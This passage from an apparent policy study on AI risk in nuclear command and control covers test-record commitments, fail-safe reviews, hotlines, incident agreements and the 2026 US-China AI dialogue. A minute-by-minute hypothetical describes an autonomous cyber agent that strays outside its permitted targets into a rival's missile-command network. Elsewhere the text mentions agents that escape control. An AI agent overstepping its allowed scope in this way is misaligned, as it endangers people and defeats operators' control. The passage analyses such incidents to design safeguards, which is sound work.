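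A promise about AI in nuclear command would share both features, and a state could also break it by accident. Someone has to decide to restore a missile's target, but a software update meant to fix an unrelated fault could remove an AI safeguard without anyone noticing. The state would then repeat its promise in good faith, unaware that it was breaking it.

### What a cryptographic commitment could prove

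Cryptography can help with a narrower worry, that a state will rewrite its test records once something has gone wrong. The usual tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters that acts as its fingerprint. Changing one letter in the file gives a completely different fingerprint. With a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. A state could use it as follows:

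1. It tests its warning software and writes a record of the results.
2. It adds a long random number to the record, computes the fingerprint and gives only the fingerprint to its rival.
3. Years later, perhaps after a false alarm, it releases the record and the random number.
4. The rival computes the fingerprint again and compares the two.

The random number prevents guessing. Without it, a rival who knew every entry on a standard form except how many of 1,000 tests the software had passed could instantly compute all 1,001 possible fingerprints and see which one matched.

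A match proves that the state held this exact record at the second step and has not changed it since. It does not prove that the tests took place or that the software in the record is the software in use. A dishonest state could also write five versions of a test report, hand over a fingerprint for each, and later release whichever suited it. A schedule fixed in advance, with one numbered fingerprint for each round of tests, would make this harder, but officials could still invent the results.

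Showing that the tested program is the one in use is the hardest part. The state could fingerprint the program it tested, and some chips can report the fingerprint of the program they are running. But this covers only the machine that contains the chip, and a different program might be running on another machine. The rival would also have to trust the chip's maker.

Daley considers related methods for AI data centres, including tamper-evident records of how operators use their chips. He wants monitoring to be "filterable", so that evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else an inspector might learn, but he regards its effectiveness against a hostile state as conjecture. He also discusses zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party show that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it. A good proof can limit leaks, but someone still has to decide how much of the remaining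 risk to accept.

Commitments would probably be more useful inside a government than between rivals. An auditor with the right clearance can compare the sealed record with the program that crews are using, so officials cannot make their test results look better by secretly changing them after an accident.

### Fail-safe reviews

The broadest internal check is the fail-safe review, a state's search of its own nuclear systems for dangerous faults. In December 1990 Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary, appointed an independent committee under the former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick to conduct one. The committee examined whether the command system could both prevent unauthorised use and carry out a genuine order. The Clinton administration made one subsequent change public in 1994, when it announced that American submarine missiles, which had lacked the coded locks found on other weapons, would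 have coded controls by 1997.

Congress ordered another independent review in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2022. The reviewers were to assess the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, their command system and the sensors that warn of attack. Congress noted in the law that new threats had arisen since 1990 in cyberspace, space and information warfare. The public can read these instructions but not the findings, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the reviewers looked at AI.

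No other nuclear-armed state is publicly known to have carried out a comparable review. The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group discussed the idea with nuclear-armed states in 2024 and 2025. It urged the five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT to jointly endorse fail-safe measures around the treaty's 2026 review conference, which ended without an agreed document. The group also hopes that national reviews will prompt talks between governments. This is plausible, since officials who find a weakness in their own system may want to ask whether their rival has it too, though they would be reluctant to say where they found it.

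### Rules, reports and audits

The best-known US rules on military autonomy largely fail to address the problem. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. OpenAI still cited the 2023 version in February 2026 when it described its agreement to supply the Pentagon.

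However, the directive applies only to weapons. It excludes cyber capabilities, and it does not apply to a model that sorts warning data or summarises intelligence for a president. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, although it must tell the defence committees when it does.

A proposal for the missing part appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*. The memo describes US NC3 as having more than 200 components and places simpler forms of AI in its early-warning sensors already. It recommends three kinds of test:

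- how often a model confidently produces false statements, measured on data like those it would meet in service, which may be highly classified;
- whether operators defer to it too readily when they are tired, distracted or under pressure;
- how the model and its operators behave when testers attack the system, for example by corrupting its training data.

Testing tired operators would address a gap in the evidence on automation bias, most of which comes from students, pilots and doctors. Under the memo, five bodies would write the framework, including US Strategic Command and the agency that maintains American warheads. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office would then apply it. The Nuclear Weapons Council, the senior group that approves nuclear requirements, has no members whose main job is AI, so the AI office and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would join it. The memo doesn't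 name anyone who could refuse to let a system into service. With so many organisations involved, each could reasonably blame another after a failure.

The United States already has a better model in the way it assesses its nuclear warheads. Every year the directors of its three nuclear weapons laboratories and the head of Strategic Command must each give a written judgement on whether the stockpile is safe and reliable, and the president forwards these judgements to Congress. The details are secret, but the public knows which officials are responsible. In a similar yearly letter, officials could state which AI tools influence nuclear warning and planning, what faults testers found, and whether they would still rely on those tools.

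Kimball goes further, proposing that military officials in every nuclear-armed state report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits to check that they follow good practice. Reports to a legislature work only if somebody there can judge them, and Wehsener and colleagues found that policymakers knew too little about AI to identify ways of evaluating systems that use it. Audits also need staff, but in May 2025 the Pentagon cut its independent weapons-testing office from 94 people to 46. In China or North Korea, no legislature or auditor could publicly fault the nuclear command, so reports and audits would not hold it to account in the same way.

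| Check | What it covers | Who would answer for a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe review | Weapons, NC3 and warning systems | No reviewer; the defence secretary decides whether to act on the advice |
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous weapons | The officials who approved the weapon and the commander who used it |
| Proposed AI risk framework | AI in NC3 and in warhead maintenance | Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office, with no named person |
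| Yearly letter, if extended to AI | AI used in warning and planning | Each official who signed |
| Independent audit | Whatever the law lets auditors see | The organisation at fault; the auditors answer only for missing it |

Senior leaders can be held accountable when it is clear who was in charge. In 2007 the US Air Force mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles across the country, and investigators later found that it had also sent nuclear missile parts to Taiwan by mistake. Defence Secretary Robert Gates removed both the air force's civilian head and its top general. Blame would be harder to assign if an officer had trusted an AI model that was built by a company, tested by one office and approved by another.

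### Whether hidden safeguards reassure a rival

Advocates sometimes expect internal safeguards both to prevent accidents and to reassure a rival that cannot inspect them, but the reassurance is less certain. In the model of surprise attack, a leader worries about the total chance that the other side will strike, whether deliberately or by accident. Suppose a government in a crisis puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 6% and of an accidental launch at 4%. If it fully believes that its rival's new safeguards halve the risk of an accidental launch, its total falls from 10% to 8%. If it thinks the safeguards have only an even chance of working, the total falls to 9%. In both cases its estimate of a deliberate attack stays at 6%, because a state planning an attack would also want to avoid launching by accident.

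Other states have a reason to believe such claims even without inspection, because a state that launches by mistake would probably suffer retaliation and so has a strong motive to make its safeguards work. In 1962 a senior Pentagon official, John McNaughton, publicly described the new coded locks on American weapons, partly hoping that Moscow would adopt something similar. The Soviet Union later installed its own, although it had reasons to want control over its weapons whatever the Americans did.

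A more recent case is discouraging. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. India admitted the accident and first blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. That August, after an inquiry, it dismissed three officers for departing from standard procedure. Pakistan rejected this outcome and repeated its demand for a joint investigation. India had done more than most states would, but Pakistan had no means of checking that the cause had been found or removed.

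Showing a rival what a system produces may work better than describing its safeguards. In late 1999 Washington and Moscow worried that the "millennium bug", a fault in how older computers stored dates, might disrupt missile-warning systems at the new year. About 20 Russian officers came to an air force base in Colorado to watch information from US warning sensors alongside Americans. They could do this without inspecting the software. If Moscow's systems had shown a false alarm, officers from both countries could have checked it against the American data.

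## Hotlines and incident agreements

During the Cuban missile crisis, a letter Khrushchev sent on 26 October 1962 took about 12 hours to reach Washington in full. Two days later, when he agreed to withdraw the missiles, he had the message read out on Moscow radio because that was faster. In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link between their leaders. Over the next 25 years, they added several agreements meant to stop an accident or a misread signal from starting a war.

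### What the Cold War agreements required

The hotline was a teleprinter link, not a telephone. Each side wrote in its own language, so nobody had to interpret in haste or judge a tone of voice. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship USS *Liberty*, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that US carrier aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Soviet forces watching the American fleet might have seen the aircraft, but they could not have told from watching why the aircraft had been sent.

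| Agreement | Who communicates | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | The two leaders | Keep the link working and deliver messages promptly; no duty to send any |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | The two governments, by hotline if urgent | Immediate notice of certain nuclear accidents and of interference with missile-warning systems; advance notice of missile launches towards the other country |
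| Incidents at sea, 1972 | The two navies | No simulated attacks or dangerous obstruction; advance warning of hazards; a yearly review |
| Nuclear risk reduction centres, 1987 | Permanent staff in Washington and Moscow | Exchange the notices that other agreements call for |
| Launch notifications, 1988 | The same centres | At least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and impact area of long-range and submarine missile launches |

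The 1971 US-Soviet accidents agreement is the closest precedent for an AI incident, because it requires states to report interference with their warning systems even if they do not know the cause. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper et al., 2026) traces this idea to an American proposal during the first strategic arms talks. India and Pakistan signed their own accidents agreement in 2007, but the United States and China have no such agreement.

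The 1972 agreement followed years of collisions and mock attacks at sea. In May 1968 the crew of a Soviet bomber died when it crashed while making low passes near the carrier USS *Essex*. Moscow wanted the agreement to set fixed distances between ships and aircraft. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Washington refused, and the two sides settled for general rules of conduct. Naval officers run the agreement, and Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) counts this as one reason for its success.

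US Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner, who promoted the risk reduction centres, hoped that staff there would also discuss nuclear doctrine and help manage incidents. Washington and Moscow agreed to a narrower role. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes a round-the-clock American office whose staff translate incoming notices, pass them to the relevant agencies and test the line to Moscow every two hours.

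### Did they reduce incidents?

The best figures on incident agreements concern encounters at sea. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, reports, citing a retired American admiral, that dangerous encounters fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the 1972 U.S.-Soviet agreement. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident between them.

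A fall from 100 to 40 is too large to be chance, but better relations may have caused much of it. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) identifies three motives for the agreement: fear that an incident would escalate, the increasingly similar surveillance operations of the two navies, and détente, the easing of tension in the early 1970s. Any of these could have made captains more careful even without a signed agreement.

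The counts also depend on what people treat as an incident. In a review of the naval historian David Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea*, Bogart says Winkler lists just over 300 reportable incidents since 1972 involving the US Navy and Soviet, Russian or Chinese forces. At 40 a year, the Soviet total alone would have passed 300 in eight years.

The years after détente collapsed are a better test. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the agreement six times in eight days around the USS *Harlan County*. Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that the head of the US Navy considered postponing the yearly review, but a Pentagon lawyer objected that the review was the place to seek redress. The American delegation went to Moscow in May, though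 it turned down the more lavish entertainment.

Three years later, Navy Secretary John Lehman said that when Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at these meetings, the harassment stopped. The US Navy also changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers. Lehman had an interest in praising the arrangement, but this is still the strongest evidence that it had an effect independent of US-Soviet relations, which were very bad at the time.

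The agreement did not restrain a government that wanted to obstruct or intimidate. *Trust Began With a Lie* (Naval Historical Foundation, 2016) describes Soviet interference with the search for the Korean airliner that a Soviet fighter shot down in September 1983. In November 2017, a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft over the Black Sea.

It is harder to show that the risk reduction centres made war less likely. They exchanged 1,800 messages in their first year, but most were routine, and Gottemoeller and Zhukov concede that little public evidence connects the centres to the absence of accidental escalation. Their best example comes from 11 September 2001, when the United States had raised its military alert level and the Pentagon's own link to Moscow was down. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the centre to tell Russia that the alert was not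 directed at it. The message was sensible, but Moscow might well have stayed calm without it, since relations were good that day and Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President Bush.

The centres have kept working through political crises. In 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, the American centre sent 1,182 notices under the New START treaty and received 891. Moscow suspended the treaty the next year but said it would continue to give notice of missile launches. Alberque and colleagues note that it warned Washington before firing its new Oreshnik missile at Ukraine in November 2024.

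### Messages that failed

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from Norway's northern coast. Russian radar operators thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry about the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar operators. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch. Specialists disagree about how close Russia came to firing.

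Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the warning would have reached the right people if Norway had sent it through Russia's risk reduction centre, which belongs to the defence ministry. This seems likely, though it assumes the centre would have passed on a notice from a country with which it had no notification arrangement.

Washington and Moscow tried to prevent a repeat by agreeing in 2000 to open a joint warning centre in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share data on missile launches around the clock. The two governments quarrelled over missile defence, funding, liability and tax, and the centre never opened. Alberque and colleagues conclude from such cases that modest, clearly defined notification agreements last, while broad and intrusive ones tend to fail.

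In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan and did not use the hotline the two armies had had since 1971, though it must have known within moments that a missile had left its launcher. It publicly acknowledged the accident about 48 hours later. No agreement clearly required a call. The two countries' 2005 agreement on missile tests leaves out cruise missiles, and their 2007 accidents agreement concerns nuclear weapons, while this missile carried no warhead. According to Pakistan's military, the missile spent less than four minutes in Pakistani airspace, so a call would probably have come after it landed, but could still have helped Pakistani commanders decide what to do next.

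On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island. Joseph Prueher, the US ambassador, spent hours trying to find a Chinese official who would take his call. China held the crew for 11 days, and contacts between the two militaries stopped for more than a year, partly because the US defence secretary restricted them.

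The US and Chinese defence ministries set up a telephone link in 2008. Except in emergencies, either side must request a call 48 hours ahead. In August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, Beijing cut off defence contacts and refused almost all senior military talks until Biden met Xi in November 2023. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

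Beijing's silence has at least two explanations. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. Even an official who wanted to help would have to wait. The US Defense Department maintains that Beijing uses contact as a reward and withholds it as a punishment.

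China does not always refuse to talk. It first used the defence link on its own initiative in 2019. In October 2020 General Mark Milley, America's top military officer, called his Chinese counterpart after intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack, and assured him that none was coming. When Milley's conversations became public a year later, critics accused him of exceeding his authority, although he testified that he had coordinated the calls with the Pentagon's civilian leaders.

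These cases suggest that a useful channel needs trained staff on duty at both ends who know who has to see each message. Norway's warning failed because it did not reach the right people. Staff also need authority to send and receive messages without waiting for a political decision, and enough practice that a call is not itself alarming. Governments must also agree to keep the channel open when they suspend all other contacts.

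### Designing a channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 Washington said it had agreed with Beijing to create a channel for AI incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the arrangement has no means of verification or enforcement. It would therefore depend heavily on rules the two sides settle before an incident occurs.

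In a narrow precedent, the United States and Russia have been able to exchange notices about cyber incidents through the risk reduction centres since 2013. In October 2016 the Obama administration reportedly used this link to warn Moscow against interfering in the US election. The link delivered the warning, but it could not settle a dispute about deliberate Russian government actions.

**What triggers a call.** A short list would stop officials from arguing about whether an event qualifies:

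- A state loses control of software or an uncrewed vehicle that may reach the other side's NC3 or warning systems.
- A state finds unexplained interference in its own NC3 or warning systems and suspects the other side's software.
- An AI fault causes a visible military change, such as a higher alert level, that the other side could mistake for preparation to attack.

The list should leave out ordinary spying and crime. If the channel carried hundreds of complaints a year about stolen data, staff might overlook a more serious message.

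The owner of a lost cyber agent has a reason to stay silent, because a call may reveal a secret operation. The two governments could agree that a first notice is not an admission of responsibility, and that it can list the affected network addresses without explaining why the software was there. Some governments would still hope that nobody noticed the intrusion, so the victim must also be able to start a call.

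Duty officers should be able to send a fixed form immediately, while informing their leaders. Gottemoeller and Zhukov observe that routine notices are in effect authorised beforehand, so senior officials don't have to call each time. This might also ease the problem Freeman describes, since China's leaders could approve the form in advance instead of drafting a response during a crisis. Leaders would keep their own hotline for decisions only they can make.

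**What the first message says.** The cause may be unknown for days. Kahn (2022), in *Mending the “Broken Arrow”*, warns that it could be hard to tell whether an automated system's action was planned, especially if the state using the system does not understand it well. The form should therefore keep to what the duty officer can know:

1. when and where the activity began;
2. whether anyone ordered it, with "unknown" as a permitted answer;
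3. what the sender has done to stop it;
4. how the receiver can recognise and remove the software;
5. when the next message will come.

When a state reports an incident without knowing the cause, leaving the cause blank is better than guessing. India's explanation of its missile accident changed over time, which gave Pakistan another reason to doubt it.

**Verifying the sender.** A familiar voice is no longer good evidence of who is calling, because software can imitate it. Officials from the two centres could instead meet in person to exchange secret keys. The sender's computer would calculate a short code from the key, the text, the time and a serial number, and the receiver's computer would repeat the calculation. The codes would not match if an outsider had changed a word, and the serial number would show if someone had resent an old message. The receiving centre should then confirm receipt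 by a separate route, in case someone has stolen the key. Both routes should run outside the military networks that an incident might disable.

The code would show only that the message came from the rival's centre, and a government can sign a lie.

Because a hotline message could be a lie, the safest rule is that the receiver may delay retaliation in response to it but never lower its defences. Technicians should keep the affected network isolated, officers should keep watching their radars, and nobody should reconnect a system merely because the sender says it is clean.

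Practice would make hotlines and incident agreements more reliable. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) recommends regular hotline tests and crisis procedures that cover AI incidents and cyber disruption. A test every two hours would show that the line works, but the two sides would have to run drills with an invented incident to find out whether a message reaches the officers who need it. In 1995, Norway's notice of a rocket launch did not reach the Russian officers who needed it.

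### A hypothetical intrusion, minute by minute

In this hypothetical case, countries A and B are in a serious crisis but have not started fighting. A's cyber force has sent an autonomous agent to map B's air-defence network and ordered it to stay away from nuclear systems.

- **Minute 0.** The agent finds a maintenance password and uses it to enter a relay server. Unknown to A, the server also carries orders to one of B's missile brigades.
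- **Minute 2.** B's security software detects the intruder and isolates the server. This contains the agent but also cuts one of the brigade's two lines to headquarters.
- **Minute 4.** A monitoring tool tells A's duty officer that the agent has connected to an address outside its permitted list.
- **Minute 5.** The officer orders the agent to stop. The copy on B's server cannot receive the order because B has isolated the server.
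- **Minute 7.** B's officers see an intruder and a dead line in the middle of a crisis. They suspect that A is preparing to attack and propose moving the brigade's missile launchers out of their garrison.
- **Minute 9.** A's centre sends the form. It lists the addresses, states that A ordered no action against B's nuclear forces, gives the cause as unknown, and includes instructions for finding and removing the agent.
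- **Minute 11.** B's centre authenticates the message and passes it to the officers handling the alarm.
- **Minute 15.** B's technicians try the instructions on the isolated server, and they work. Radars and satellites show no launch.
- **Minute 18.** B's commander postpones the move, keeps the server isolated and asks A whether the agent has reached anything else.

During the call, A made a claim that B could test before the launchers moved. If they had moved, A's satellites might have detected them, and A's commanders might have concluded that B was preparing to fire. The call did not repair the brigade's line or prove that A was telling the truth.

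Small changes to the scenario would make the call of little or no use. If B's security software had struck back automatically at minute 2, it would have damaged A's network several minutes before the first message, which could then only have helped prevent another round. If the agent had corrupted B's warning data at minute 2 so that screens showed a submarine-launched missile ten minutes away, B would have authenticated the message one minute before the expected impact. If A's duty officer had had to wait two hours for a minister's approval, B would have moved its launchers long before the message was sent.

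A's officer might also have dismissed the alert, as OpenAI's staff did with an early warning before the Hugging Face break-in. B could then have called first, and A might have learned from that call that its own agent had strayed.

### A ready excuse for an attacker

Such a channel could help an aggressor. A state could attack a rival's nuclear command, report an accident and gain time while the victim hesitated. An attacker can already make that claim in public or on an ordinary telephone, but a dedicated channel might make it more believable.

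How believable it is depends on what accompanies it. Suppose B thinks an intrusion is equally likely to be accidental or deliberate. An innocent state and an attacker would both say it was an accident, so the words alone leave B at 50%. Now suppose an innocent state would supply working removal instructions 80% of the time and an attacker only 20% of the time, because doing so would wreck its own operation. If the instructions work, the chance that the intrusion was an accident rises to

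(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%.

If no working instructions arrive, the probability falls to 20%. A well-prepared attacker might give up one tool and keep another hidden. If attackers would supply working instructions 60% of the time, receiving them raises the probability only to 57%, so B should keep searching its network.

A warning that arrives before the victim complains is also more convincing than an excuse that follows an accusation, because an attacker who wants an intrusion to stay secret has no reason to announce it. In the hypothetical, A wrote before B had said anything.

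A state that stays silent can also come under suspicion. India made no call in 2022, and Alberque and colleagues report that some Pakistani leaders still believe the launch was a deliberate provocation or test. Even a plausible accident does not excuse the state that caused it. The victim can still demand compensation, and other states should not believe a fourth report of such an accident from a state that has already made three in a year.

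Beijing worries instead that safety arrangements will encourage the United States to take more risks near China. Its behaviour at sea is consistent with this worry. Redden and Saunders argue that China harassed American surveillance ships and aircraft to discourage their missions by making them more dangerous, and that better rules would not remove this motive. A channel for AI incidents could also encourage risk-taking, because a cyber force that expects to explain away a mistake might send its agents closer to a rival's nuclear networks. The channel would therefore work better alongside a rule that keeps agents away from those networks.

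## Stability talks between nuclear powers

A hotline is useful once something has gone wrong, and it works best if both sides already understand the words in the message. Stability talks can build that understanding beforehand, but the United States halted its talks with Russia in 2022, China suspended nuclear talks with the United States after a single meeting, and India and Pakistan have held no formal nuclear talks for more than a decade. Diplomacy in the autumn of 2026 revived the idea of such talks, with AI as one of the main subjects, but the officials in charge of the AI talks mostly deal with trade.

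### What a meeting can do that a message cannot

Officials who meet regularly can compare doctrines. Suppose a country moves its mobile missiles out of their garrisons in most serious crises as a precaution, but its rival's analysts think it would rarely do so unless it meant to attack. Before the launchers move, the rival puts the chance of an attack at 5%. If it believes that an attacker would certainly move its launchers and that a peaceful state would do so only 10% of the time, seeing them move raises the chance to 34%:

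0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.34.

If the rival has learned in earlier talks that a peaceful state would move them 90% of the time, the same sighting raises the estimated chance of an attack only to about 5.5%. A hotline message sent that day would reassure the rival much less, because an attacker would send it too. A state could also establish such a routine to hide an attack, but the rival can at least check a peacetime explanation against years of its own satellite images.

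Meetings also give officials time to learn what the other side fears. In June 1967, at Glassboro, New Jersey, McNamara tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would make both countries less safe, because each would build more missiles to overcome the other's. Kosygin was indignant at the idea that a country should not defend its own people. Five years later the two governments signed a treaty limiting such defences. Persuasion explains only part of the change, because Soviet leaders also worried about the American lead in the technology.

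Talks can prepare the ground for narrower agreements too, as the first US–Soviet strategic arms talks did for the accidents agreement of 1971.

Governments can announce talks with little effort, so an announcement is weak evidence of progress. Better signs are that the two sides keep meeting when relations are poor, that people who plan or run nuclear operations take part, and that the governments publish terms they both accept. The best sign is a changed procedure, such as a new rule on who must confirm an alarm. Outsiders may never hear of such a change, so they can easily underrate talks that produced one or assume that unproductive talks achieved something in secret.

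### Washington and Beijing before 2026

The longest-running exchange on the subject is a Track 2 dialogue, one between experts outside government, that Brookings and Tsinghua University began in 2019. Participants cannot commit their governments, so they can explore ideas that officials would have to reject. They have worked on a shared glossary of AI terms, and the proposals that Sisson and Jiang published in September 2026 came from members of the group. The dialogue has outlasted two breakdowns in official contact. Outsiders cannot tell how much it contributed to the Biden–Xi statement of November 2024 on human control.

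Official nuclear talks between the United States and China were short-lived. On 6 November 2023, Mallory Stewart, the US assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, met Sun Xiaobo, the head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, in Washington. It was the first such meeting in nearly five years. The US suggested practical steps, including advance notice of missile launches, and later said China had not given a substantive reply. China suspended the talks in July 2024, blaming US arms sales to Taiwan.

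In May 2024 the United States and China held one day of official talks on AI in Geneva. Officials from the White House and the State Department met a delegation led by the Chinese foreign ministry. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. They issued no joint statement and did not meet again in this format before President Biden left office.

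Yet the human-control statement also came in 2024. That September, while nuclear talks were suspended, China notified the United States before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. Beijing was evidently willing to take individual steps while refusing a regular forum in which Americans could ask for more.

### Two texts of one agreement

Trump and Xi revived the AI talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. The South China Morning Post (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for a formal dialogue between the governments. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Bessent described something narrower, a protocol to keep AI models away from non-state actors.

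The next exchange took place in New York in September, when Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the meeting as part of a round of trade negotiations. Lonergan reports that the American side proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. After Xi visited the White House later that week, each government published its own account of what they had agreed. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reproduces the American text, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one.

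| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |
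| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention of this |
| Nuclear arms control | Trump called for talks among the United States, Russia and China | No mention of this |

The two accounts are nearly identical in substance, and neither connects the AI dialogue with nuclear weapons. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that Xi said during the talks that AI must stay under human control. However, neither government stated this as a purpose of the dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel.

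The disagreement over the name could affect which faults count as incidents, although Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as saying it "respects the US side's wording". Many people outside the Trump administration use "super intelligence" for systems far more capable than any human. An official who read the term that way might decide that a fault in an older model inside a missile-warning network was not an "SI incident". The two sides could remove the problem by defining an incident by its effects, whatever they call the software.

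"Strategic stability" is a harder case because American nuclear planners usually use the term narrowly, to mean crisis and arms-race stability, while Chinese officials apply it to the whole relationship. In May, the US and Chinese presidents agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, said its basis of "respect" includes respect for each side's core interests and choice of political system. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that the Taiwan question bears directly on strategic stability between the two countries.

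Neither use is wrong. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to draw up an action plan for this relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Because the two uses differ, Washington could expect the plan to cover missiles and warning systems, while Beijing could fill it with trade, Taiwan and law enforcement.

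### Has the AI dialogue met?

By late November 2026, there was no public sign that the promised exchange had taken place. Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due. Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the 19 November meeting, *Xi Jinping Meets US President Trump* (Yang and Wang, 2026), records that Trump listed super intelligence, along with farm goods and energy, as a field for closer cooperation, but it mentions no session of the dialogue. In his interview on 20 November, Bessent described the understanding on humans in military decisions but did not claim that a session had taken place.

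The two governments may have met privately, or they may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange. The exchanges can be counted in more than one way, because both texts call the November talks the "next" exchange, which treats the September discussion as an earlier one, while Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* calls the November talks inaugural.

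Bessent leads for the United States in practice. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes him as the lead American official on relations with China and names He Lifeng as the counterpart he met to set up the dialogue. Neither government has published a list of delegates. Both men have their president's confidence, which matters in Beijing, where officials hesitate to speak before the leadership has decided what to say. But both are responsible for economic policy, and neither could explain how his country's officers would check a missile warning. A quarrel over tariffs could also end the AI talks. In September the two sides extended their trade truce by only two months beyond 10 November.

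Neither side has described an agenda that includes nuclear forces. Bessent expects the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He has also mentioned autonomous agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly discussed civilian cases. Kyle Chan of Brookings gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist, thought each country would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. Only Sisson raised nuclear command, saying both leaders should quickly learn of an incident there.

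This agenda could still help, because an AI agent that escapes from a company's laboratory might get into a military network, and the governments could discuss that risk without revealing anything about their missiles. Either side could also use Bessent's phrase about human judgment to ask how officers use AI when they assess an attack. Until one of them does, the dialogue covers accidents that might lead to a nuclear crisis but not how nuclear forces would behave during one.

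### The American worry about its lead

American officials have defended their reluctance to go further by citing the need to keep the US lead in AI. Trump said in September that he did not want to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. Bessent told CNBC in November that American laboratories needed to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, The Straits Times reported. On this view, slowing down would make the world more dangerous because a less careful rival would catch up.

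That is a much stronger argument against limits on AI than against talks. Lonergan points out that the dialogue and the incident channel would not restrain innovation in either country or alter the balance of AI power between them. The United States could lose some advantage if it taught Chinese developers better testing methods, but a test that catches dangerous behaviour in a Chinese model also protects Americans.

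Chris McGuire, a former White House official, helped draft the American promise on human control. According to VOA, he thinks talks about cooperation are harder because China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. He thinks the modest results of September may be near the limit of what the relationship allows, though he still sees value in helping each government understand the risks.

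### The military channel

American and Chinese officers and defence officials hold their own talks through the Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group, which met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the Chinese military's international cooperation office led the Chinese side. The two sides agreed on the importance of practical communication measures and discussed further channels for managing a crisis, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). China's Ministry of National Defense described an in-depth exchange on avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation in *Chinese and U.S. Defense Establishments Maintain Coordination on Dialogues at Different Levels* (2026).

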